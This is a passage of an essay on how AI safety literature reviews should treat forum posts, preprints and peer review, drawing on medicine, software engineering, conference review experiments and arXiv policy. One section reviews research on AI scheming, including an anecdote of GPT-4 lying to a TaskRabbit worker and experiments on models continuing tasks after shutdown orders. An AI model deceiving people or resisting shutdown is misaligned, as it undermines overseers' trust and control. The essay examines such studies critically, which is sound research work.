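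They could use it safely because it came from a randomized trial whose design they had already checked for bias. Medical reviewers can be flexible about where information appears because they restrict the kind of study it comes from. Conceptual research has no equivalent of the randomized trial, so an AI safety reviewer who drops the condition on venue has no standard study design to require instead.

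Health researchers also grade the reviews themselves. According to *Appraising systematic reviews*, they often use AMSTAR 2, a checklist for reviews of healthcare treatments. *Interventions in overcrowding of emergency departments* explains that the assessor answers "yes", "partially yes" or "no" on each of 16 points and then rates the review as high, moderate, low or critically low. One point is whether the reviewers searched comprehensively.

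Many reviews fall short there. *The quality of systematic reviews/meta‐analyses assessing the effects of ankle–foot orthosis* applies the checklist to reviews of ankle braces for stroke patients. All but two got only a "partial yes" for their search, and limited coverage of grey literature was one of the main faults. By that standard, an AI safety review that searched only databases of published work could not get a full "yes", even with carefully chosen keywords.

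Medical reviews often fall short of the guidance. *Prevalence of orofacial and head pain* reports that only 8 of 24 reviews had searched grey literature, and it counts Google Scholar searches, which would turn up few forum posts. AI safety reviewers who skip informal sources are doing what many medical reviewers do, but they probably miss more, because more of their field's theory appears in informal sources.

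### Scoring a source in software engineering

Software engineering is a closer parallel to AI safety than medicine is, because its practitioners put much of what they know into blog posts, talks and videos. *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (2019) notes that the field's widely cited review guidelines did not explicitly discuss such material. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) provided that guidance in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*. A multivocal review is a systematic review that covers informal sources as well as published research. The term comes from education research in the early 1990s.

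Garousi and colleagues begin with seven yes-or-no questions about whether to include grey literature at all. Reviewers consider, for example, whether the formal literature lacks evidence or agreement, whether context matters to the subject, and whether practitioners have written a lot about it. A single "yes" is enough to favour inclusion. Garousi and colleagues concede that the context question would get a "yes" for almost any topic in software engineering, so the test rarely keeps informal sources out.

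They make one exception, for mature academic topics with clear boundaries, such as the mathematics of formal methods, which engineers use to prove that software behaves correctly. Reviewers can leave out grey literature on such topics and lose little, because practitioners write little about them. The exception does not fit agent foundations, which is also mathematical, because the field is young and much of its mathematics first appeared on a forum.

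Knowing when to stop searching is harder on the open web than in a database. For a review of when to automate software tests, a Google search returned 1,330,000 hits. The reviewers read the first 100 and continued only if the last page still had something relevant. Garousi and colleagues suggest stopping when new sources add no new ideas, when the reviewers have read a fixed number of hits, or when they have used all the evidence. The Alignment Forum is small enough for the last option, so Arb Research could process a whole year of its posts.

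Reviewers then score each source on 20 points.

| Criterion | Questions about the source | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the publisher reputable? Does the author belong to a reputable organization, have other work in the field, and have relevant expertise? | 4 |
| Method | Are there a clear aim, a stated method, good references and stated limits? Does the work address a specific question and a particular population or case? | 6 |
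| Objectivity | Is the presentation balanced, the central statement objective, and the author free of vested interests? Do the data support the conclusions? | 4 |
| Date | Is there a clear date? | 1 |
| Related sources | Does the author link to or discuss the key related work? | 1 |
| Novelty | Does the work add something unique? Does it strengthen or refute a current position? | 2 |
| Impact | How many citations, links, shares, comments and views does it have? | 1 |
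| Type of outlet | Is it a book, government report or similar (1 point), a news article, video or similar (0.5), or a blog post, email or tweet (0)? | 1 |

Publication format therefore accounts for only one point in 20. Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources from the review of test automation. A blog post scored 13 even though it had no date, no references and no stated limits. An undergraduate thesis got the full point for its outlet but scored only 12 overall. The other three, including a YouTube video, scored between 15.5 and 19. All five would have passed the suggested cutoff of 10.

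The checklist has some advantages for forum research. Hyperlinks count as references, so a post doesn't lose points for lacking a bibliography. Popularity is worth no more than one point, which limits how much a community's votes can affect which posts a review includes.

Different reviewers might score the same source very differently. The blog post got full marks for having no vested interest, although it was about test automation and appeared on the website of LogiGear, a company that sells test automation. All the points carry equal weight, so a clear date counts as much as conclusions that follow from the data. The checklist is also largely untried. When Garousi and colleagues wrote it, they knew of no multivocal review in software engineering, including their own, that had used such a thorough assessment.

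It is also a poor fit for conceptual work. Many agent-foundations posts have no data or population, and none of the 20 points covers whether an argument is valid. A well-known researcher could post a proof with a false step and outscore an unknown writer whose proof is correct.

### Recording what reviewers reject

Readers can check a selection only if the reviewers record what they rejected. The AI Risk Repository, an MIT project, does this. As of December 2024, it listed more than 1,000 risks from 56 published frameworks, and anyone could suggest another. According to its *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each suggestion against written criteria, and a public spreadsheet shows every inclusion and exclusion.

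One person then extracts and classifies the risks in each new document, taking unclear cases to the rest of the team. Peinemann and Olcay each did the selection and extraction independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Using a single reader halves the work, but the team can't tell how often a second reader would have decided differently.

Riedel and Deibel also kept and tagged works in their library that they judged not to be about safety, borderline cases they wanted to revisit, and a few posts that seemed unlikely to qualify. Arb Research released its code and its 3,300 candidate links. A later reviewer who disagrees with either team's judgment can start from that team's material instead of searching again.

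Other surveys give much less detail. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. They used 333 sources, including peer-reviewed papers, news stories, newsletters and social media posts. They limited the literature search to 20 days because the evidence was changing so fast, which is a clear stopping rule. But their account of the method contains no search terms or inclusion criteria, so another team could not repeat the search, and it does not explain how they weighed a newsletter against a journal article.

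### Marking and grading sources

Labeling each source's format takes little effort and is useful. Riedel and Deibel sorted works into ten types, including journal articles, manuscripts and web content, and they needed those labels to notice that posts reversed their trend. Arb Research gives titles and authors but not formats, so a reader has to follow each link to see whether it is a conference paper or a forum post.

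Labels can be wrong or out of date, however. The AI Risk Repository labels the 13 documents it added in December 2024 as seven reports, four preprints and two journal articles. One of the "preprints" is a 2022 survey of AI's long-term effects by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone. The Association for Computing Machinery had already published it in conference proceedings, and the reference for it includes the association's DOI. A reader who used the labels to pick out peer-reviewed work would wrongly discard this paper.

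*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses general-purpose AI for policymakers, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. It puts an asterisk beside references to preprints and web pages from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, has no asterisk. Neither do preprints from universities or blog posts from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

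The asterisk seems meant to warn readers that a work comes from a company and has not passed outside review. This is sensible because a company has an interest in how its own models look. The software engineering checklist includes a similar question about vested interests, but here readers can see the answer beside each reference. The mark is less useful for judging theory, because it does not distinguish an unreviewed university preprint from a journal article.

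Bengio and colleagues also moved much of the checking from the sources to the review itself. Outside specialists read early drafts. The national nominees, senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then read the combined text. Those companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose documents are marked with asterisks. Review on this scale can catch a claim that goes beyond its source, but few research teams could organize it.

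An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), acknowledges that not all its sources were peer-reviewed, but commits to using only high-quality ones. One of its written criteria is that a work should engage thoroughly with the existing scientific literature and interpret it accurately. A reviewer can apply this criterion to a forum post as easily as to a paper. It would favour posts that connect their ideas to academic research, and might count against an original post on a question academics had not yet studied.

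None of these surveys publishes a score for each informal source, probably because scoring would take too long. Scoring Arb Research's 3,300 candidates on 20 points, at half an hour each, would take 1,650 hours, or about 41 working weeks for one person. A reviewer could instead score only the posts that support a conclusion in the review, which would often be a few dozen.

The reviewer would also need to record which version of each post they had read. A library guide from ATSU, a US health sciences university, tells reviewers to record the name and web address of every grey-literature source they search, along with the search terms and the date. The date is especially important for forum research because an author can rewrite a post after a reviewer has graded it.

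## Whether informal sources make a review less rigorous

A reviewer who includes forum posts can expect critics to say that the review is less rigorous. They could mean that the works in the review are unreliable, or that another team could not repeat the review. These are separate problems, because a team could document its procedure perfectly and still include unreliable papers.

The repeatability of a review depends mostly on record-keeping, including dated copies of posts and reasons for each rejection. Decisions about which posts to include are harder to repeat, because two reviewers may disagree about whether a post meets the written standard. A peer-review-only rule spares reviewers those decisions, since anyone can look up where a paper appeared. But reviewers who use the rule rely on the judgments of conference committees and journal referees, who also disagree with one another.

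### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested the consistency of its peer review by giving the same papers to two committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers into two groups, and had each group assess those papers independently.

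The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to the chosen papers, split the reviewers at random into two committees, and did not tell them that a second committee existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
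|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | excluded | 118 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected if both decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

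Two committees that each accept a share p of papers at random will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 p was 0.227, which gives a random disagreement rate of 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on clearly fewer papers than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same quantity for ICLR, another large machine learning conference, without duplicating any reviews. Huang built a statistical model from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, then simulated two committees for each paper with a recorded decision. The two committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because reviewers revise their scores after talking to each other, and the model therefore overestimates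 how much their agreement reflects the paper's quality.

Most of this disagreement seems to be about merit rather than correctness. The 2021 chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers that one committee had accepted because of such a flaw, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Many of the other split decisions were close. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if papers that one committee marked as borderline are counted as agreements.

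Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but the result supports a modest use of peer review, as a screen against weak work.

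For most machine learning papers, resubmission offsets some of the luck in peer review. Cortes and Lawrence traced hundreds of the papers rejected in 2014 to later versions elsewhere. Agent-foundations researchers are less likely to get a second chance because they often have few suitable venues and little career reason to keep trying.

### Theorems, experiments and arguments

Different kinds of research are reliable for different reasons. A theorem is reliable if its proof is correct, which anyone with the right training can check. The proofs in *Logical Induction* are no weaker for being on arXiv. Referees are useful here because somebody has to check the proofs, and many people who write literature reviews cannot. But acceptance by a good venue does not guarantee that the referees read every line.

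*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. One pass searched for errors, and another discarded false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics. The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. When they planted 90 errors in other papers, the system caught 60% of them, so it probably missed many real ones too.

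Most of the mistakes were small, such as a typo in a formula. But the system flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. In one ICLR paper, it objected to a proof that assumed two graphs' end nodes must match if a combined summary of those nodes matched, which does not follow. Bianchi and colleagues did not test rejected papers or forum posts, so unreviewed work may well be worse. Even so, a reviewer whose conclusions depend on a theorem should find someone to read the proof, wherever it appeared.

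Readers cannot check an experiment in the same way, because they see only the report. Their trust depends on whether the researchers used proper controls and released their code and data, and on whether anyone else got the same result. A referee can ask for a missing control but rarely reruns the experiment. If the code is available, later researchers can rerun an experiment from a blog post as easily as one from a journal article.

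Some unreviewed experiments are very bad. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers with suspicious notes or blanks in their text. One submission describes its tables as containing "simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that such a note does not prove the experiment never took place. A rule that admits every preprint would let in the 10 arXiv papers, but a reviewer applying almost any written standard for evidence would exclude them after a single reading.

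Conceptual arguments have neither a proof nor data, so a reader has to judge whether the definitions fit the problem, whether the examples support the conclusion, and whether someone has already made or refuted the argument. An outside specialist is especially useful for the last question, since forum readers may all be unaware of the same older literature. Peer review therefore probably adds more to a conceptual essay than to a theorem, even though conceptual essays in AI safety are less likely to go through it.

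### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Reference lists offer a simple test of how closely referees read, because a cited work either exists or does not. Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who use these models do not always notice. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, each of which had passed three to five reviewers. Sixty-six of the references were complete inventions. One named its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe, and another listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author.

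GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, found the references by scanning 4,841 papers, so about 1% of the papers were affected. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but its staff checked each case by hand. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports the conference board's reply that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author may have asked a language model to format a reference to a real work. This is a fair point, but the board also says it had told reviewers to flag fabricated references, and these still got through.

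Fabricated references are increasing quickly. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in 20 papers (0.3%) from 2024 and 275 papers (2.6%) from 2025 at three language processing conferences. Both counts are lower bounds. The 2025 rate was 4.0% for workshop papers and 1.9% for main conference papers, perhaps because stricter selection removed some of the worst papers or because more careful authors aimed for the main conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar rise at a computing education conference, from 3 fabricated references in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

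*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than these counts to showing what review itself changes, because it compares preprints with the versions that journals later published. It examined 2,241 biology preprints with references that could not be matched to any known work. About 85% of the fabricated references were still there after publication, so authors, referees and editors together had removed only about one in seven. AI conferences may differ from biology journals, but they are much busier, so it would be surprising if they did far better. NeurIPS submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025.

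Some referees also delegate part of their work to language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at ICML 2026, whose organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a rule that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using one anyway. The choice of rule had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted, so the experiment is no evidence that language models made the decisions worse. Still, "assessed by experts" may sometimes describe a review that a language model partly wrote.

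Fabricated references are a narrow test of peer review, since a referee can miss one while catching a serious error in the argument. But their presence in accepted papers shows that acceptance is poor evidence for any particular detail of a paper. Literature reviewers who rely on a detail have to check it themselves, as they would with a forum post.

### How forum readers check a post

Comments on a forum post can arrive within hours and continue for years, and later readers can see them. Journal referees usually write only for the editor and the authors, so readers of the published paper don't see their concerns.

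Votes are less informative. LessWrong users vote for a post mostly because they think other people should read it, and established users' votes count for more. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, which helps distinguish a popular remark from a convincing one. A high score on a post shows that regular users found it valuable, but few of them will have checked its proofs.

LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate posts that are at least a year old, assess how well they have held up, and vote on them. This gives users hindsight that a referee cannot have. In the first annual review, which covered 2018, they ranked the opening post of *Embedded Agency* among the best of that year. But users can nominate only posts they remember, so a post that nobody noticed at first will probably never be reviewed.

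This uneven attention is the main weakness of forum scrutiny. Suppose each careful reader has a chance q of noticing a particular flaw, and n people read the work carefully. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each careful reader has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, three referees have about a 49% chance of catching it between them. A popular post with 15 careful readers has a 96% chance, compared with 20% for a post with one. These numbers are illustrative, and the 96% is too high because forum readers often share assumptions and so miss the same things. Peer review guarantees a few readers, while a forum post may get many or none. A post without critical comments may be sound, or nobody may have read it closely.

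David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, thinks forum writers too easily mistake their posts for progress. In his view, referees would quickly demolish much of this work because it repeats research the author did not know about or is not fully thought through. He believes preparing a paper forces him to think more clearly. He recommends starting with an arXiv paper rather than insisting on a journal, because it brings many of the benefits without the burden of peer review.

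Defenders of forum publication reply that public comment is much faster than peer review and lets everyone see the criticism. They add that, for some projects, preparing conference papers might halve research output and push people toward questions that suit a conference. Even some machine learning researchers who want clearer writing from the forums consider conference review a poor remedy.

The NeurIPS experiments support that last reply, but they do not address the charge of duplication. If an economist solved the same problem in 1985, fast comments from people who have read the same blogs will not reveal it. Nobody seems to have measured how often posts repeat earlier academic work. A reviewer could estimate this roughly by asking specialists in the nearest academic discipline to look for earlier versions of the ideas in a random sample of posts. Until someone does, Manheim's claim is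 a plausible judgment from a person who knows both systems.

### The dispute over functional decision theory

An inclusion rule can remove criticism from a review, as in the debate about functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 preprint. Under this theory, an agent should choose the best output for its decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, published his objections on his blog in December 2018, so a peer-review-only rule would exclude them.

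In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer offers to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin someone, in exchange for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks the person should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, they should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

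The two sides compare different groups of people. Among everyone with a secret, those who would refuse to pay may do better because fewer of them face blackmail, but once people have received the demand, those who pay do better. Schwarz judges a choice by the options the person still has, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge the procedure that produced the choice.

He also had more ordinary academic complaints. He thought the paper made a significant point but did not define the theory clearly enough, place it properly in the existing literature, or argue adequately for its main claims. Manheim expects referees to find these faults in forum work.

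In September 2019 another philosopher, William MacAskill, posted a critique on LessWrong with a more extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor had simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in 10²⁴ cases. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

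The recommendation follows from comparing policies before the prediction. An agent who always takes the left box will find a bomb there only once in 10²⁴ cases, whereas an agent who always takes the right box loses $100 every time. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than

$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that these odds no longer matter to an agent looking at a live bomb. Defenders of the theory replied in the comments that the situation is almost impossible, and that an agent should follow the policy that does best across all the situations it might face.

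MacAskill also argued that the theory is not well defined, because it depends on whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. It does the same arithmetic as an ordinary calculator if its users read the minus sign as "positive", but gets nearly everything wrong if they read it in the usual way. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. If the same is true of the agent and the predictor's simulation, the theory may not determine what the agent should do.

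A peer-review-only rule would exclude the preprint, Schwarz's report, and MacAskill's post and the replies to it. It would still admit *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the *Journal of Philosophy* paper in which Levinstein and Soares defend the same theory. A strict review could therefore cite a peer-reviewed defence of the theory but omit its two best-known critiques. Both critics are professional philosophers. Schwarz first raised his serious objections in a referee's report, and readers know about them only because he decided to publish it informally.

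### Standards of evidence in research on scheming

The case for stricter standards is more persuasive when informal sources report experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute examined studies of whether AI models scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals that people do not want them to have. The researchers observed that much of this work appeared in blog posts and social media threads. As far as they could tell, none of the primary studies they discussed had been formally peer reviewed.

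"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers reported that a chimpanzee named Washoe had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and took this as evidence of real language. They had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

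Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretations. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to block bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

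Their point about controls is easiest to see in experiments on shutdown. A model might be told to finish a task at all costs and then told to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, it could be resisting shutdown or simply confused by conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it is just as inconsistent there, the shutdown result is little evidence of self-preservation.

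Some researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour reply that controls matter less in their work because they are trying to disprove a universal claim, such as "this model always follows its rules", and one clear counterexample is enough. This is a good answer to whether a behaviour can happen at all. It does not explain how often the behaviour happens or why, which is what most readers want to know when they see the word "scheming".

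Several of the original researchers had also described their findings as preliminary. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, opened one widely cited post by saying the post was less rigorous than a published paper. Summerfield and colleagues praise such warnings but note that people who cite the work often drop them. A reviewer can avoid this by repeating the warning in the review.

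It is less clear that peer review would have prevented these faults. The Gardners, who raised Washoe, reported her signing in 1969 in *Science*, one of the most selective journals in the world. Terrace's reanalysis appeared in the same journal ten years later. Researchers changed their minds because of his systematic counting, and a reviewer can look for that kind of evidence in a blog post too. *Lessons from a Chimp* was a preprint, so a 2025 review that accepted only peer-reviewed work would have excluded it along with the studies it criticizes.

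### What unpublished trials changed in medicine

Medicine offers better evidence about what happens when reviewers add unpublished work. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Companies seeking drug approval have to give the FDA their trial results, whether or not they publish them.

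| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. The published results also made the drugs' average effect look 32% larger than the full data did.

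Adding unpublished data can make a treatment look better or worse. Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of Reporting Bias on Meta-analyses of Drug Trials*, added unpublished FDA results to 41 estimates of how well various drugs worked. The drug looked less effective in 19 cases, more effective in 19, and the same in three. Reviewers who leave out unpublished work therefore cannot assume that it biases their results in a known direction and correct for it.

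Part of this lesson applies to conceptual research, where objections are more likely than theories to stay on blogs and forums. Schwarz's and MacAskill's critiques are examples, as is Max Harms's post on corrigibility. A review restricted to published papers may make a theory look less disputed than it is, much as the journals made antidepressants look more effective than they were.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The unpublished drug trials had protocols, patients and standard measures of depression, and FDA staff had examined the results, whereas forum posts often go unchecked. Researchers could also use the agency's files to count the missing trials, but nobody keeps a similar register of abandoned ideas.

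Reviewers can combine drug trials statistically because each one estimates the drug's effect, but ten forum posts that repeat an argument do not make it ten times as strong, and one sound counterexample can refute the argument in all of them. A reviewer of conceptual work gains most from informal sources by looking for objections that the published papers have not answered and judging whether those objections succeed.

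## Turning forum work into citable papers

A review with a strict inclusion rule can still cover forum work if researchers rewrite it in a form the rule accepts. Posting a preprint is easier, but it helps only with reviews that accept preprints. For other reviews, researchers need a journal or conference willing to publish the work.

### The case for putting posts on arXiv

In 2022, alignment researchers debated on LessWrong whether more forum posts should go on arXiv. Supporters expected arXiv papers to turn up in searches that would miss a post, and to reach machine learning researchers who never visit the forums. They also hoped citations would accumulate, since people are more willing to read a paper that others have already cited, and some of those readers will cite it too. They agreed that most posts fell below arXiv's standard and should stay on the forum.

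A research consultant who had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies agreed, saying that the summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or the publication repositories did not index. This is one person's account, but governments and companies are the readers a forum post is least likely to reach.

The evidence on citations was mixed. David Manheim described three papers that grew out of forum work. One began as a post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. That paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more after that. The other two were much newer, and no citations to them had appeared on Google yet. Nobody can say how many citations Garrabrant's post would have received on its own.

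### What the conversion costs

One of the two uncited papers was about agent foundations. Issa Rice had spent less than 20 hours writing a forum post on why people work on the subject, not counting earlier reading and thinking. Turning it into a paper took Rice another 89 hours. Manheim, who had pushed for the paper, probably spent another 20 to 60 hours on it and put the total closer to 150. The conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

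Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations improved the work, but that the hours spent on scholarly style, page margins and diagram software were not worthwhile.

Other authors converted their posts and still failed to get them onto arXiv. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had posted an analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to solve new examples long after memorizing its training data. arXiv rejected a plain PDF of the page as a "blog post". Nanda then paid someone about $200 to typeset it in LaTeX, and arXiv rejected that version too, without saying why. Other researchers in the discussion thought the content was clearly suitable.

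Steven Byrnes had similar trouble with a forum sequence on the safety of brain-like AI. He hired someone to convert it, but arXiv rejected it without giving a reason, so he posted it on OSF, another repository. He could only guess whether the moderators disliked the layout, the casual tone or the mix of disciplines.

By contrast, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv had never had a problem and usually needed less than 15 minutes per submission. Most of the effort evidently goes into making a post look and read like a paper, which people who write papers have already done by the time they submit.

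One commenter suggested that anything that took less than 300 hours probably should not go on arXiv. That seems too strict, since arXiv accepted Rice's paper, which took about 170 hours at most, including the original post.

### How arXiv has narrowed the route

Language models have since made typesetting much cheaper, but they have also made arXiv warier. Gault (2026) describes four changes within a year.

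The most important one for conceptual work came in October 2025, when arXiv's computer science section began requiring proof of peer review for review articles and position papers. arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and, according to The Decoder, considered many of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. The change mainly affects newcomers with a university address. It probably matters less to forum writers, because those outside universities often needed an endorsement already.

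In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-generated papers. CERN Courier reports that moderators need clear proof, such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, some authors have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

Since October 2026, each person has been limited to submitting two papers a month. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, notes that the limit covers all subjects and counts rejected submissions, but not papers that a co-author submits. A separate limit of three papers under consideration at once dates from 2024.

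Avasthi (2026) objects that the supply of volunteer moderators, rather than the amount of research, now determines how much science enters the record each month. She thinks the peer-review condition and the monthly limit are both turning an open archive into a kind of journal. But arXiv does have a real problem. Boboris reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and describes the limit as a stopgap.

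The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, slightly more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If the pressure continues, arXiv may well add further restrictions.

### Which conceptual writing the rules affect

The peer-review condition applies to certain types of paper, whatever their subject. The table gives estimates of how it would affect familiar examples if their authors submitted them to the computer science section today. Moderators would decide the actual cases.

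| Type of writing | Example | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems with proofs | *Logical Induction*, natural latents | None |
| A new theory or risk, supported mainly by argument | *Functional Decision Theory*, *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Uncertain, because moderators could see either research or a position paper |
| Survey of open problems | *Embedded Agency* | Peer review needed first |
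| Plan for future research | A typical research agenda | Peer review needed first, and moderators may decline research proposals anyway |
| Philosophical critique | Wolfgang Schwarz's report on functional decision theory | Peer review probably needed first |

Of the ten well-known works discussed earlier, six have complete versions on arXiv. Three of those are mainly mathematical and would probably be no harder to post there now. The other three, *Functional Decision Theory*, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Embedded Agency*, are the kind of conceptual research that reviews used to be able to include by accepting preprints. Reviews that accept preprints may therefore capture less of this work in future, even if researchers write just as much of it.

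One suggestion in 2022 was to submit conceptual essays to arXiv's computers and society section, but that no longer helps because the section is part of computer science. Authors can still use other archives, such as OSF or PhilPapers, a philosophy archive with a reputation for lighter moderation, but a reviewer who searches only arXiv will miss papers posted on them.

Authors can also get peer review before posting to arXiv. The *Call for Papers* of AIJ, an established artificial intelligence journal, invites position papers and reviews of research fields as well as ordinary articles. But by the time such a paper reaches arXiv, it already satisfies a peer-review-only rule, and the author has lost the speed that is a preprint's main advantage.

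The monthly limit hardly affects someone who converts their own posts. At Rice's pace of 89 hours per paper, producing the 24 papers a year that arXiv allows would take 2,136 hours, more than a full-time working year. The limit would matter to a volunteer who used AI tools to convert other people's posts in bulk.

### A journal for conceptual alignment research

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to provide the missing peer review. Its founders criticize both informal venues and existing journals and conferences. They say that forums are extremely fast and a few posts get deep scrutiny, but most get little attention from experts, who earn no academic credit for giving it. They add that workshops often select papers poorly and are expensive to attend.

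They chose a journal over a conference mainly to publish papers throughout the year. They also wanted to recruit referees from neighbouring disciplines, whereas a conference usually relies on the people who submit papers to referee them.

The journal's scope suits agent foundations unusually well, and lists it by name along with decision theory, learning theory and moral philosophy. A submission must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The submission could offer a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed.

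They judge papers on correctness, insight and value. Correctness includes stating serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract. A good synthesis of earlier work can qualify as insight, even without a new discovery. Value is a demanding criterion, because the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

Editors reject some submissions without sending them to referees. These include benchmark papers, tests of models' abilities that offer no theoretical advance, surveys without deep synthesis, and agenda or position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. *Embedded Agency* would probably pass this screening because its puzzles are themselves a conceptual contribution, but an essay that mostly explains what its author plans to study would not.

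The eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism; the philosopher Seth Lazar; and the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Benjamin Van Roy. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a 2026 Fields Medal. Jess Riedel, who earlier compiled the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database with Angelica Deibel, manages the journal with Dan MacKinlay.

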